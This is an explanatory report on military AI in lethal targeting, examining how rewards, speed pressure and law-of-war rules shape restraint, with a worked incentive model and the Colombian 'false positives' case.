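# Incentives and Restraint in Lethal Targeting with Military AI

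## What is decided when a military chooses a target, and where does AI enter?

Targeting is the process of choosing which people and objects to attack, in what order and with which weapon. Armed forces have used computers for this for decades. More recently they have added machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. It can pick out vehicles in drone footage, rank possible targets and guide some weapons to targets that no person has individually approved. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), a paper for the think tank Centre for European Policy, describes such systems in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

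When a military can attack a target, it must also decide whether to show restraint, which means not attacking, delaying or using less force. The law of war, the body of rules on conduct in armed conflict, requires restraint in some cases, such as when the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Commanders can also show discretionary restraint, which goes beyond what the law requires. An incentive structure is whatever makes one targeting choice more rewarding than another for a person, a unit, an organisation or a trained machine. The dispute over AI in targeting is largely about whether the incentive structures around these systems weaken restraint.

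### One strike, step by step

In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that it would soon be possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. The phrase became an unofficial slogan, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts, and later grew to include "engage" and "assess". Those six verbs are now the steps in US doctrine for strikes during an operation, a sequence soldiers call the kill chain. Allies use close variants. Italy, for example, describes a version with an extra step, "exploit", in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016).

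In a hypothetical case, a drone crew is looking for a truck that carries a missile launcher and sees a shape in the video feed that might be one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018), the most senior US military officers, list the possible outcomes of this "find" step in their targeting manual. Staff may recognise a target they had already planned for, mark the truck for fast action, pass it on for slower planning, or keep looking. They may also discard it or enter it on the no-strike list, the register of things forces must not attack. Either of these last two choices ends the possible strike before anyone has considered a weapon.

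At the fix step, analysts train sensors on the truck until they have its exact position and a positive identification, which is based on observed characteristics such as its appearance or electronic signals. The strike should not proceed without that identification. Analysts also estimate how long the launcher will stay within reach, which limits the time for the remaining steps. The next step is to track the truck. If it drives under trees and the sensors lose it, staff have to repeat the fix step and perhaps the find step.

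Most of the restraints on a strike apply in the step called "target". Staff check that hitting the launcher still serves the commander's aims. They check the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when troops may use force) and the lists of forbidden and restricted targets. They estimate the damage to people and property nearby, choose a weapon and seek approval. If the estimate exceeds limits set for the theatre of war, the decision goes up to the secretary of defense or the president. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that nobody should decide on a strike that endangers civilians "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* notes that this can be the longest of the six steps, which makes it the obvious place to try to save time when a strike is urgent.

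The order to engage comes next. Identification continues during the attack because the scene can change (a bus pulls up beside the truck), and the people controlling the attack can call it off until the weapon can no longer be recalled. The assess step then confirms whether the weapon hit and gives a first estimate of the damage. This step can prevent a second attack, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against ordering on the basis of this first estimate unless a miss is confirmed.

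Software can do part of the work at every step. It can flag the truck in the footage, combine readings from several sensors to classify and locate it, and follow it from frame to frame. It can rank the truck against other candidates, suggest a weapon and pass the proposal up the chain of command. In some munitions it steers the final approach, and after the strike it can compare images and draft the damage report. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, list command platforms in the United States, Israel and China whose uses span command, targeting and synthesizing reports. Outsiders usually find it hard to establish how much of this happened in a particular attack. The manuals prescribe the checks but offer no evidence that a given staff carried them out.

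### Planned and dynamic strikes

US doctrine separates deliberate targeting, which covers planned strikes, from dynamic targeting, which covers targets that turn up too late for the plan. Air Force planners normally work 72 to 96 hours ahead of the daily order that assigns aircraft to targets, and analysts may have been building the file on a target for weeks before that. About five of these daily orders are in progress at any time, from one that staff are assessing to one that is still a statement of aims. The senior commander can approve the list of targets, with or without changes, or reject it. Once the plan is approved, authority to fire normally passes to the crews.

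A dynamic strike may have to be completed within minutes. The U.S. Air Force says the steps are the same in substance and differ only in timing, but timing greatly affects the checks. Its manual advises commanders to consider running the steps simultaneously. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can go from detection to attack with far less coordination and a much shorter approval. The commander of the air campaign may delegate the decision to a subordinate in the operations centre, and a crew may need clearance from a controller outside the centre.

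According to the same manual, staff have less time to think about fuse settings or the direction of attack, and an aircraft diverted from another task may be carrying the wrong bomb, which raises the risk to civilians and friendly troops. The commander has to weigh that risk against the danger of letting the target go. A launcher that escapes may fire, and may hit civilians too.

When a strike is decided quickly, earlier preparation can make up for some of the lost restraint. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a planned operation in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan that ended in a quick strike on 16 September 2003. Beforehand, US teams put up posters and used radio broadcasts to tell civilians to avoid activities in the area. Nobody could have organised the broadcasts in the last few minutes before the strike. When intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village that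 night, staff used imagery to assess the risk of collateral damage, and an AC-130 gunship identified the target and attacked after receiving clearance. The military counted eight enemy dead.

### Software that advises and weapons that select

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to attack to a person. The standard example is Project Maven, which the US Defense Department launched in 2017. Its software searches drone footage for objects of interest, because analysts had more video than they could watch. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, writes in a 2026 paper that the algorithm identifies targets and people decide what to do about them. The group also cites press reports that Anthropic's language model Claude was used in Maven during the 2026 Iran war.

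An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships against incoming missiles, can do this. A sailor may be able to switch it off, but *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on such weapons, points out that a person can't watch and react as fast as the gun does. Even an advanced drone is not autonomous in this sense if a pilot chooses each target from a distance.

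Autonomy and AI are separate properties. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) quote the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". They point out that decades-old missile interceptors and even landmines fit this definition. In 2026, a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on a similar definition for lethal systems, adding the condition that the engagement results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood consider that too broad as well, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground. States have still not agreed on binding rules. At their review conference in Geneva in November 2026, they agreed to two more years of work, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

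Maven keeps every point at which a person can stop an attack, at least on paper, so restraint depends on how well people use them. With Phalanx, the decision to switch the gun on replaces the later approvals. According to Anews, the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. After activation, restraint has to come from conditions that engineers programmed in advance, or from someone switching the weapon off in time.

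Real systems blur this line. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it dives onto a target, may switch between waiting for human authorisation and attacking on its own, and that advisory software can shape a lethal decision without carrying it out. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse the official categories. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes treating the whole software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. This proposal has some merit, because if software selects and ranks the candidate targets and a tired officer approves nearly all of them, "advice" describes the software's formal role better than its actual one.

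### Where a reward can sit

The people and machines in this chain are not all rewarded for the same things. Ukraine gives drone units points for confirmed kills, which they can exchange for equipment. A targeting staff has a reason to nominate more targets if its superiors judge it by the number it nominates. In Gaza, the Israeli system Habsora recommended bombing sites at a volume no human analysts could match, according to investigative reporting that Küsters and Conradie cite. Political and military leaders also create rewards when they announce what they value. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, has called for AI adoption at "wartime speed", so an official who delays a system for more testing is working against a declared priority.

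The last place is the reward function, the numerical score that a machine-learning system is trained to maximise. If designers give an image-recognition model credit for every launcher it spots and no penalty for false alarms, it will learn to report launchers too readily, and instructions to the crew will not change that.

These rewards can conflict. A unit may earn points only for kills it can prove on video, which gives it a reason to identify its targets properly, while its headquarters presses for volume. But the kill chain biases them all toward attacks, which are easier to count and reward than refusals, whatever a scheme's designers intend. A completed strike leaves footage, coordinates and a damage report. When an analyst discards a truck at the find step because it might be carrying fuel, the decision leaves much less of a record, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether the analyst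 was wise or timid.

The U.S. Air Force warns its staff that the daily rhythm of operations can draw them into "blind target servicing", hitting what is on the list without asking what it achieves. This can happen without AI, but AI makes the list longer and refills it faster.

### The critique and the reply

Küsters and Conradie make one of the strongest cases against these systems. The United States and Israel both give a person the formal power to veto each target the software proposes. Küsters and Conradie argue that this safeguard fails because targets arrive faster than anyone can examine them and reviewers cannot see how the software reached its answer. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence, and institutions value speed and treat accountability as a burden. Under those conditions, in their view, approval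 becomes a formality, and more accurate software doesn't solve the problem because nobody has time to catch the errors that remain.

This argument holds even if nobody in the chain wants an unlawful attack. It is enough that each person passes targets along a little more readily than before. Americans for Responsible Innovation reaches a similar conclusion from the military side, arguing that speed, volume and broken communications make autonomy useful but are also the conditions in which human checks work worst. The weak point is the evidence. Küsters and Conradie base their claim that the vetoes do not work as designed on investigative reporting and outside legal analysis, not on the militaries' own approval records.

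Defenders of AI in targeting point to humans' poor record. Analysts miss things, especially when they have more footage than they can watch. Although Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to limit autonomous attacks, it calls Maven the clearest example of automation improving accuracy and reducing analysts' errors. Soldiers, unlike machines, get frightened and angry, and they also protect each other. *Warfare* cites research in which up to 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. A system that logs what the sensor showed, what the software recommended and who approved the strike gives investigators evidence even if comrades won't talk. Commanders who know about the log may also take more care.

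Another argument for AI is that it saves time. If software finds the launcher in two minutes instead of forty, the staff have thirty-eight more minutes to check for civilians before it moves. Küsters and Conradie accept that AI could in theory reduce civilian deaths under different controls, but they deny that it is doing so now and think the available evidence points the other way. That evidence is difficult to interpret. Better recognition of objects in video does not show that fewer civilians die, and a high death toll does not show that software caused it, because commanders also decide how much civilian harm they will accept. Much depends on whether a headquarters uses the time it saves to check the same target or to strike the next one.

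## When does the law of war require an attacker to hold fire?

Most of the modern rules on attack are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It had 175 parties in June 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran, which went to war in 2026, signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Many of its rules still bind all three as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do because they believe they are obliged to.

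An attacker must hold fire when the target is civilian or its status is too doubtful, when the enemy has surrendered or can no longer fight, and when the attack would do excessive harm to civilians. Attackers must also take precautions, which often means waiting.

### The rules in the treaty

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Article 48 sets out the general duty, and Article 52 defines which buildings, vehicles and other objects are military objectives. An object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A warehouse that held rockets last month and holds flour today does not qualify, even if it is still on a target list. Software that recommends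 targets from stored data can wrongly recommend such a warehouse when the data is old.

Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) interprets those words in its 2009 *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. On its reading, a farmer who occasionally plants a roadside bomb loses his protection while he travels to the spot, plants the bomb and withdraws. He regains it afterwards, even if he has done this before. A man whose regular role is to fight for an organised armed group has no such protection between attacks. The ICRC did not want a rule that protected these fighters between attacks while regular soldiers could be targeted at any time.

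Under the ICRC's interpretation, someone who only recruits for an armed group or handles its money is still a civilian, so it is risky to infer from a man's phone contacts that he is a fighter. The US Department of Defense's legal manual defines direct participation more broadly, including civilians who "effectively and substantially contribute" to an adversary's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) recounts that critics in Congress called this a "global outlier".

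Article 41 protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people who cannot defend themselves because they are wounded, sick or unconscious. They lose the protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The article also applies if the attacker did not recognise that a person was *hors de combat* but should have.

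Article 40 forbids ordering that there be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this, or fighting on that basis. The older Hague Convention of 1907, to which the United States is a party, also forbids declaring that "no quarter" will be given. In March 2026 Hegseth promised "no quarter, no mercy for our enemies" at a press conference on the Iran war. Oona Hathaway, a former special counsel to the Pentagon's general counsel, called such a declaration a war crime, according to Alaska Native News' *'No Quarter' Declaration by Pete Hegseth 'Constitutes a War Crime'*. She objected to the words themselves, which do not show that any unit refused a surrender, and President Trump had earlier promised immunity to Iranian soldiers who laid down their arms.

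The proportionality rule applies only once the target is lawful. Article 51 bans an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Proportionality depends on what the attacker expected, so a death toll alone cannot prove a violation. The article also forbids attackers to bombard several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. Even if the enemy unlawfully hides behind civilians, the attacker still owes those civilians every protection in the treaty.

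Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. They must give effective warning of an attack that may affect civilians, where circumstances permit. If several objectives offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

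This last duty assumes that someone is still watching. A drone pilot guiding a missile to its target may see a child walk into view, but an officer who switched on an autonomous weapon an hour earlier may see nothing. The treaty does not specify to whom the change must become apparent.

The ICRC treats the main duties in Article 57 as custom, in civil wars as well as wars between states: verifying targets, minimising civilian harm, refraining from disproportionate attacks and cancelling unlawful ones. It says the same of the rule on civilians who take part in hostilities, and Israel's High Court has accepted that rule as custom too. Outside the treaty, then, the argument is mostly about what the rules mean. (Other rules, such as the ban on putting a price on an enemy's head, the duty to review new weapons and the duties of commanders, regulate the system around an attack.)

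### How much doubt is too much?

Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 similarly requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that houses, schools, places of worship and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes are not in military use.

Few lawyers think that any doubt at all requires an attacker to hold fire, and Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, writes that no authority or scholar currently claims this. Such a rule would prevent almost any attack on a person out of uniform. The ICRC asks for the certainty that an attacker can reasonably reach, given the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm that a mistake would do to troops or to protected people. It does not demand the standard of proof of a criminal trial.

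In the first edition of its manual, in 2015, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained the presumption, arguing that it would demand unrealistic certainty in war and might encourage defenders to mix with civilians. It reversed its position in July 2023, after years of criticism from scholars and members of Congress. Commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

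An attacker may still attack with "some doubt", but must honestly and reasonably believe in the circumstances that the target is a military objective, and must take feasible precautions to verify it. The manual sets no fixed standard of proof, but it rules out "mere speculation". For example, if nothing else is known about a man of military age, his age and sex alone are not enough to make him a target. The suggested checks include comparing the location with no-strike lists, rechecking targets approved some time ago and gathering more imagery.

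The change may be smaller than it looks. Voss argues that an attack seems to require the same evidence under both versions, although civilians may benefit now that the decision starts from protection. The manual still refers to "feasible precautions", while the treaty requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify targets. Some lawyers also object to the word "presumption", including Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, a 2023 post for Articles of War, a law blog at West Point. Critics of the change worry that the new rule will make US troops too cautious.

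Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, supports the revision in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). He rejects a single threshold of certainty. In his view, an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target would be more valuable if correctly identified, and less when a mistake would do more harm. He points out that proportionality already works this way, and that good officers do most of this weighing by intuition.

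Schmitt's account is probably close to how careful staffs behave, but it lets incentives influence the decision. A staff that wants to strike can raise its estimate of the target's value, which lowers the certainty it needs. The manual also lists "the time and resources reasonably available" among the relevant circumstances, and a headquarters that demands faster strikes partly determines how much time is available. In the Department of Defense's announcement of the revision, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, officials stressed that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance". Voss mentions the worry that decision-makers will exploit the vagueness because no court can test their good faith. She also describes the opposite worry, that they will be too afraid to decide, and the possibility that most will act reasonably.

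### A suspected fighter in a family house

In a hypothetical case, an armed group's mortar has been firing on an army position. Targeting software matches a man's face and phone to the leader of the mortar team, and analysts think the match is 70 percent likely to be right. He is at home with three civilians. Staff expect a strike on the house to kill everyone inside. They think his death would silence the mortar for a week, until the group replaces him.

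The first question is whether he is a lawful target. If the software had flagged him only because he is a young man who lives near the firing point, that would be speculation. The attack would be unlawful, and nobody would need to weigh the threat from the mortar against the harm to the family. The actual evidence is stronger, but no rule establishes whether a 70 percent match score is enough. The score can be read as a probability only if someone has tested how often matches with that score are correct.

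The duty to verify is more helpful. If a drone can watch the house for another two hours, or an analyst can check the phone against a second source, the staff must use that option unless something more urgent needs the drone or the analyst. If they skip a feasible check, they breach the duty even if the man turns out to be the mortar leader. They can do less checking if the mortar is about to fire. So at 70 percent, when there is time to check further, the law requires them to hold fire and keep looking.

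Suppose the extra checks raise the figure to 95 percent. The staff now have to consider proportionality, and they might try to calculate it. Schmitt suggests discounting a target's value for doubt about its identity, about whether the weapon will work and about whether success will bring the intended benefit. He proposes this for the question of verification, but staff could borrow the arithmetic. If the bomb has a 90 percent chance of killing the man, and his death has a 50 percent chance of silencing the mortar, the expected gain is:

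0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 7 days ≈ 3 days of quiet

The attacker must weigh that benefit against three civilian deaths, plus a 5 percent chance that the man is a fourth civilian. The calculation makes the estimate of the benefit more realistic, but it cannot settle whether three deaths are "excessive" for three days without mortar fire. The treaty doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military benefit can justify. The value of those days also varies, because a mortar that pins down a brigade during an offensive matters more than one that hits an empty field. Voss similarly argues that officers cannot in practice turn the factors in the US manual into numbers.

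The rule still limits attacks. Hardly any lawyer would accept twenty civilian deaths for one rifleman, and many would accept one death to stop a major attack. Between those cases, honest commanders can disagree. A civilian-casualty threshold is a number of expected deaths above which an attack needs higher approval or is refused. It does not settle whether the deaths expected from an attack are excessive. If the threshold is five, a junior officer may be allowed to approve this strike, but three deaths could still be excessive.

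The law may also require the staff to wait even when an immediate strike would be proportionate. If the man drives to the mortar alone every morning, they can hit him on the road and spare the family. They must wait if that is feasible, which on Schmitt's account it is as long as they do not give up military advantage. Waiting is not feasible if the mortar will do serious damage overnight.

The duties continue after the order to fire. If six children run into the courtyard while the crew can still divert the bomb, the crew must reconsider the strike and abort it if the harm would now be excessive. If the man walks out with his hands up, Article 41 prohibits attacking him, however valuable a target he was.

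### Restraint that commanders choose

The law requires all of the restraint in this example. Governments often want more, and they usually impose it through rules of engagement. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) points out that these rules must comply with the law of war. They can also be stricter than the law. For example, US policy on counterterrorism strikes has at times required "near certainty" about the target, which is more than the Pentagon's manual requires.

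Discretionary restraint of this kind is easy to withdraw. In 2025, while the legal rules on targeting stayed the same, Hegseth confirmed that he had Trump's approval to repeal limits on airstrikes and raids abroad. According to The Hill, the new directive widened the range of people US forces could target beyond the earlier focus on senior leaders of terrorist organisations. Human Rights Watch says that Hegseth also abolished teams and other mechanisms meant to limit harm to civilians.

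Pressure to produce more strikes is therefore likely to weaken discretionary restraint first, because a commander who gives it up breaks no law. Required restraint is harder to abandon openly, but much of it depends on judgements about what is feasible, reasonable or excessive, and the same pressure can influence those judgements.

### Must an attacker capture when it is safe?

Lawyers disagree about whether the law of war requires an attacker to capture a lawful target rather than kill him when capture would be safe. Suppose the mortar leader is asleep and unarmed in a village that the attacker's troops firmly control, with a patrol outside his door. He is a lawful target and has not surrendered, but the patrol could arrest him without danger to anyone.

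The ICRC's position in its 2009 guidance is that force against a lawful target must not exceed what is actually necessary to achieve a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. If there is plainly no need to kill, soldiers should give the enemy a chance to surrender. The ICRC does not ask them to take extra risks to do this, and it expects the limit to matter mainly in places that a force controls, and much less on an open battlefield.

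Goodman (2013), in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, argues that states agreed to a similar limit in the modern treaties. He relies partly on the ban in Article 35 on methods of warfare that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", which he thinks covers killing a man whom soldiers could simply arrest. He also draws on the protection in Article 41 for anyone "in the power of an adverse Party", which he thinks can cover an enemy who is defenceless but not yet in custody. This limit would apply only in narrow circumstances. In 2006 Israel's High Court similarly held that forces should, if they can, arrest civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, though it drew on the principle of proportionality in Israeli domestic law.

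Many military lawyers reject this. W. Hays Parks, a longtime law-of-war adviser to the US Army and the Pentagon, attacked the ICRC's section on the use of force in a 2010 article subtitled "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect". He argued that it applied policing standards to combat and had no basis in how states fight. *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule* (Corn, Blank and colleagues, 2013) also denies that any such rule exists. Opponents of the rule argue that an army attacks the enemy force as a whole, so a soldier is a target because he belongs to that force, whether or not he is dangerous at that moment. He can stop being a target by surrendering. They also object on practical grounds that the patrol cannot know that the sleeping man has no grenade under his pillow, and that a soldier who stops to consider the least harmful option may die.

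Both sides cite the same sentence from an ICRC commentary on the treaty, which states that members of armed forces or armed groups "may be attacked at any time". The Department of Defense quotes it in the 2016 edition of its *DoD Law of War Manual* to support attacks on enemy personnel, and the ICRC quotes it in the 2009 guidance. The sentence establishes whom soldiers may attack and when, but not how much force they may use.

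The wording of the treaty mostly favours the military lawyers. The precautions in Article 57 protect civilians and do not mention enemy fighters. Article 42 does require attackers to offer a chance to surrender to someone who has parachuted from a stricken aircraft into enemy-held territory, unless he is plainly engaging in a hostile act. The drafters would have had little need for this rule if they had believed in a general duty to offer surrender. Goodman's strongest support is Article 41, because a man surrounded in his sleep is in the patrol's power in any ordinary sense of the phrase.

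A drone crew can rarely take prisoners, so the dispute affects few remote strikes directly. It matters more when software locates a fighter where troops could reach him. A commander who orders a strike in that situation relies on the view of Parks and Corn, whereas ordering an arrest would comply with the law on every view.

### Mercy, routine and machines

Soldiers sometimes hold fire when the law does not require it. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer collected accounts of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not shoot. One was George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War and saw a man run along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but this man looked to him like a fellow creature. Walzer accepts that it would have been permissible to fire, but he is interested in how the soldiers came to see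 the enemy as a person rather than a target.

Mercy of this kind is unreliable. The poet Robert Graves, another of Walzer's examples, once saw a German soldier taking a bath. He did not want to shoot a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot him.

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, argue that autonomous weapons threaten the human capacity behind such refusals. They start from the history of systematic killing, in which organisations sorted people into categories and killed them by routine, without needing to be angry. According to a summary of the article by the research programme Intimacies of Remote Warfare, the people in the system feel less responsible as targeting becomes a computerised routine, and the people it targets become objects. Beyond saying that machines cannot feel mercy, Renic and Schwarz claim that this way of killing encourages its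 users to value the targets less.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) builds on this with the work of Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist who studied how ordinary people come to take part in atrocities. Routine breaks the work into small technical tasks, which leaves people few occasions to ask whether the whole thing is wrong. The article connects this with "moral deskilling", the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. An officer who no longer makes hard decisions about killing may be worse at making one when it comes up.

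The best-known reply comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who holds that engineers could build weapons that never break the law of war. In Paul Scharre's summary, such weapons "wouldn't seek revenge" or get angry or scared, and they could stop killing the moment it was no longer lawful. *War criminality* (2022), by Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, quotes this summary in order to dispute it. Still, a machine with no fear for its life can wait for a clearer view of a possible enemy when a frightened soldier might fire.

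The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller made a related objection in 2023. He argued that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human, while the people who actually fight are often exhausted, biased and short of compassion. Schwarz and Renic responded to him in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025).

Arkin's argument is strongest where the law requires restraint. A machine that could reliably recognise a surrender would be an improvement on a soldier who wants revenge for a dead friend. The argument doesn't help with the man Orwell saw holding up his trousers, because he was a lawful target. A machine that followed the law perfectly would have shot him unless its commander had ordered it to spare people in his position. Commanders can give orders like that, and a machine under such orders would spare people more consistently than Orwell and Graves did. But somebody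 has to think of the case in advance and be willing to give up a lawful kill.

The argument from history also has limits, because the worst systematic killings targeted people whom the law protects, on the orders of leaders who wanted them dead. Routine can also serve restraint. Checking targets against a no-strike list is a routine, and it protects civilians even when the staff are tired or angry. But Renic and Schwarz give a reason to doubt that lawful routines keep people alert to the cases those routines miss.

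Schwarz extends the concern to decision-support systems, where a person still approves each attack. According to Tank's *Elke Schwarz*, these systems place people in a chain of action that favours speed and scale, which erodes moral restraint. Armed forces could test this claim. If it is right, officers who approve software-generated targets should question fewer of them as the months pass, even when the quality of the recommendations stays the same. They could look for this pattern in approval logs if the logs recorded refusals and requests for more checking as carefully as strikes.

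## How can a reward for killing weaken the decision to hold fire?

Schwarz worries that people lose the habit of restraint. A reward for killing can have much the same effect on someone who has kept that habit, because it changes which choice benefits them. Economists worked out the mechanism by studying ordinary jobs, and the wars in Colombia and Vietnam show what can happen, even without AI, when an army rewards killing.

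### The work nobody measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests did not measure. The usual economic models of the time could not represent this objection because they gave the worker only one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives the worker several, so pay affects how workers divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

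Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house. He divides his time between things the owner cannot measure, such as attention to detail, and finishing by the agreed date, which the owner can measure. The owner pays him a fixed sum plus a bonus for punctuality. The builder finds an hour of either task equally burdensome, but only an hour spent on punctuality earns him more money. With any bonus, however small, he therefore spends no time on detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless to the owner, and that people will do some work without a bonus. They prove that the best contract is then a flat fee. A builder on a flat fee still works a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he divides them as the owner asks.

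The result is this stark because time spent on one task is taken from the other. If doing one task makes the other easier, the same mathematics gives a larger bonus for the task the owner can measure.

In targeting, the measured task is usually the kill, while tasks such as taking a second look, waiting for a family to leave and discarding a doubtful target go unmeasured. Declined strikes leave little to count, so a crew rewarded for kills has reason to spend its next hour finding another target instead of checking this one. Preparing a strike sometimes helps with checking, because a crew has to follow a truck to hit it and may learn who is inside. But once the crew is sure of a hit, watching longer does not increase its reward.

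Holmstrom and Milgrom describe two remedies besides flat pay. They write that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives", and that an employer can give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A no-strike list is a constraint, and a legal adviser who gets no credit for strikes is an example of divided work. Both depend on commanders not overruling them to get results.

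### When does firing pay?

A small model shows how a reward can change a decision about one person. It is illustrative, and the numbers are invented. A drone operator sees a man digging beside a road at night and has to decide whether to fire. Let p be the probability that he is a lawful target, R the reward for killing a lawful target, C the penalty for a wrongful killing and q the chance that anyone discovers it. Holding fire earns nothing. The expected gain from firing is:

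pR − (1 − p)qC

Firing pays when this is above zero, which means when

p > qC / (R + qC)

Suppose an operator gains 6 points for killing a combatant and loses 60 if investigators discover a wrongful killing. If they discover half of all wrongful killings, firing raises the operator's expected score only when he is more than 83 percent sure the target is a combatant. If they discover one in twenty, the threshold falls to 33 percent. The operator is no crueller and the evidence is the same, but the scoring can now favor shooting a man who is probably a civilian.

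This version assumes that only lawful kills earn the reward. A headquarters that cannot tell a dead farmer from a dead fighter will pay for both, unless someone discovers the mistake. The expected gain then becomes:

pR + (1 − p)[(1 − q)R − qC]

| Chance of discovery (q) | Certainty needed if only lawful kills earn R | Certainty needed if undiscovered wrongful kills earn R too |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
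| 20% | 67% | 55% |
| 10% | 50% | 9% |
| 5% | 33% | none: firing always pays |

The two versions barely differ under close scrutiny but diverge sharply as scrutiny weakens. Once q falls below R/(R + C), which is about 9 percent here, killing a known civilian has a positive expected return. At 5 percent, that return is 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 60 = 2.7 points. Better identification would then protect nobody, because the operator gains by firing whatever the sensor shows.

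Doubling the reward lowers the first threshold as much as halving the chance of discovery does. If the reward starts at 6 points and investigators find half of the wrongful killings, either change lowers the threshold from 83 to 71 percent. The reward could be money, points for equipment, as in Ukraine, or a superior's approval for a longer list of targets. In a trained machine, it would be part of the reward function.

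The model's threshold is the level of confidence at which firing becomes worthwhile, while the law sets its own standard of reasonable belief. If a reward lowers the threshold but leaves it above the legal standard, it may only reduce caution that the law never required. The reward begins to endanger civilians the law protects when the threshold falls below that standard.

### Colombia's false positives

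Colombia had long been at war with left-wing guerrillas when Álvaro Uribe became president in 2002. His government enlarged the army and rewarded it for killing guerrillas. Over the next six years, soldiers lured or abducted civilians, often homeless people, petty criminals or the mentally ill. The soldiers killed them, put weapons on the bodies and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these cases "false positives". The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights estimated that there may have been as many as 5,000 victims.

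*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) describes how the rewards worked. A secret army directive of November 2005 set payments for killing or capturing members of illegal armed groups. It allowed at most 15 rewards for top leaders but set no limit for low-ranking fighters. Nobody had to authorise the operation in advance, and soldiers could justify a killing with intelligence that arrived afterwards. In principle the money was for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some received it. Informal rewards had begun earlier. One soldier said a killing earned his unit 15 days' leave, and that soldiers tried to "earn" leave when holidays approached.

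Captures counted for less than killings. A soldier recalled that his commander, Colonel Torres Escalante, insisted on hearing about killings. In 2017, a Philippine police officer told Amnesty International about a similar scheme, in which headquarters secretly paid for each person killed in an anti-drug operation and paid nothing for an arrest.

Acemoglu and colleagues adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to an officer who can put effort into fighting guerrillas or into murdering civilians and passing them off as guerrillas ("false positives"). Weak courts make the murders easier, which helps them tell murder from accident. If soldiers were murdering for rewards, false positives should rise most where courts are weak, whether or not real guerrilla deaths rise. Accidental civilian deaths should rise along with real combat deaths.

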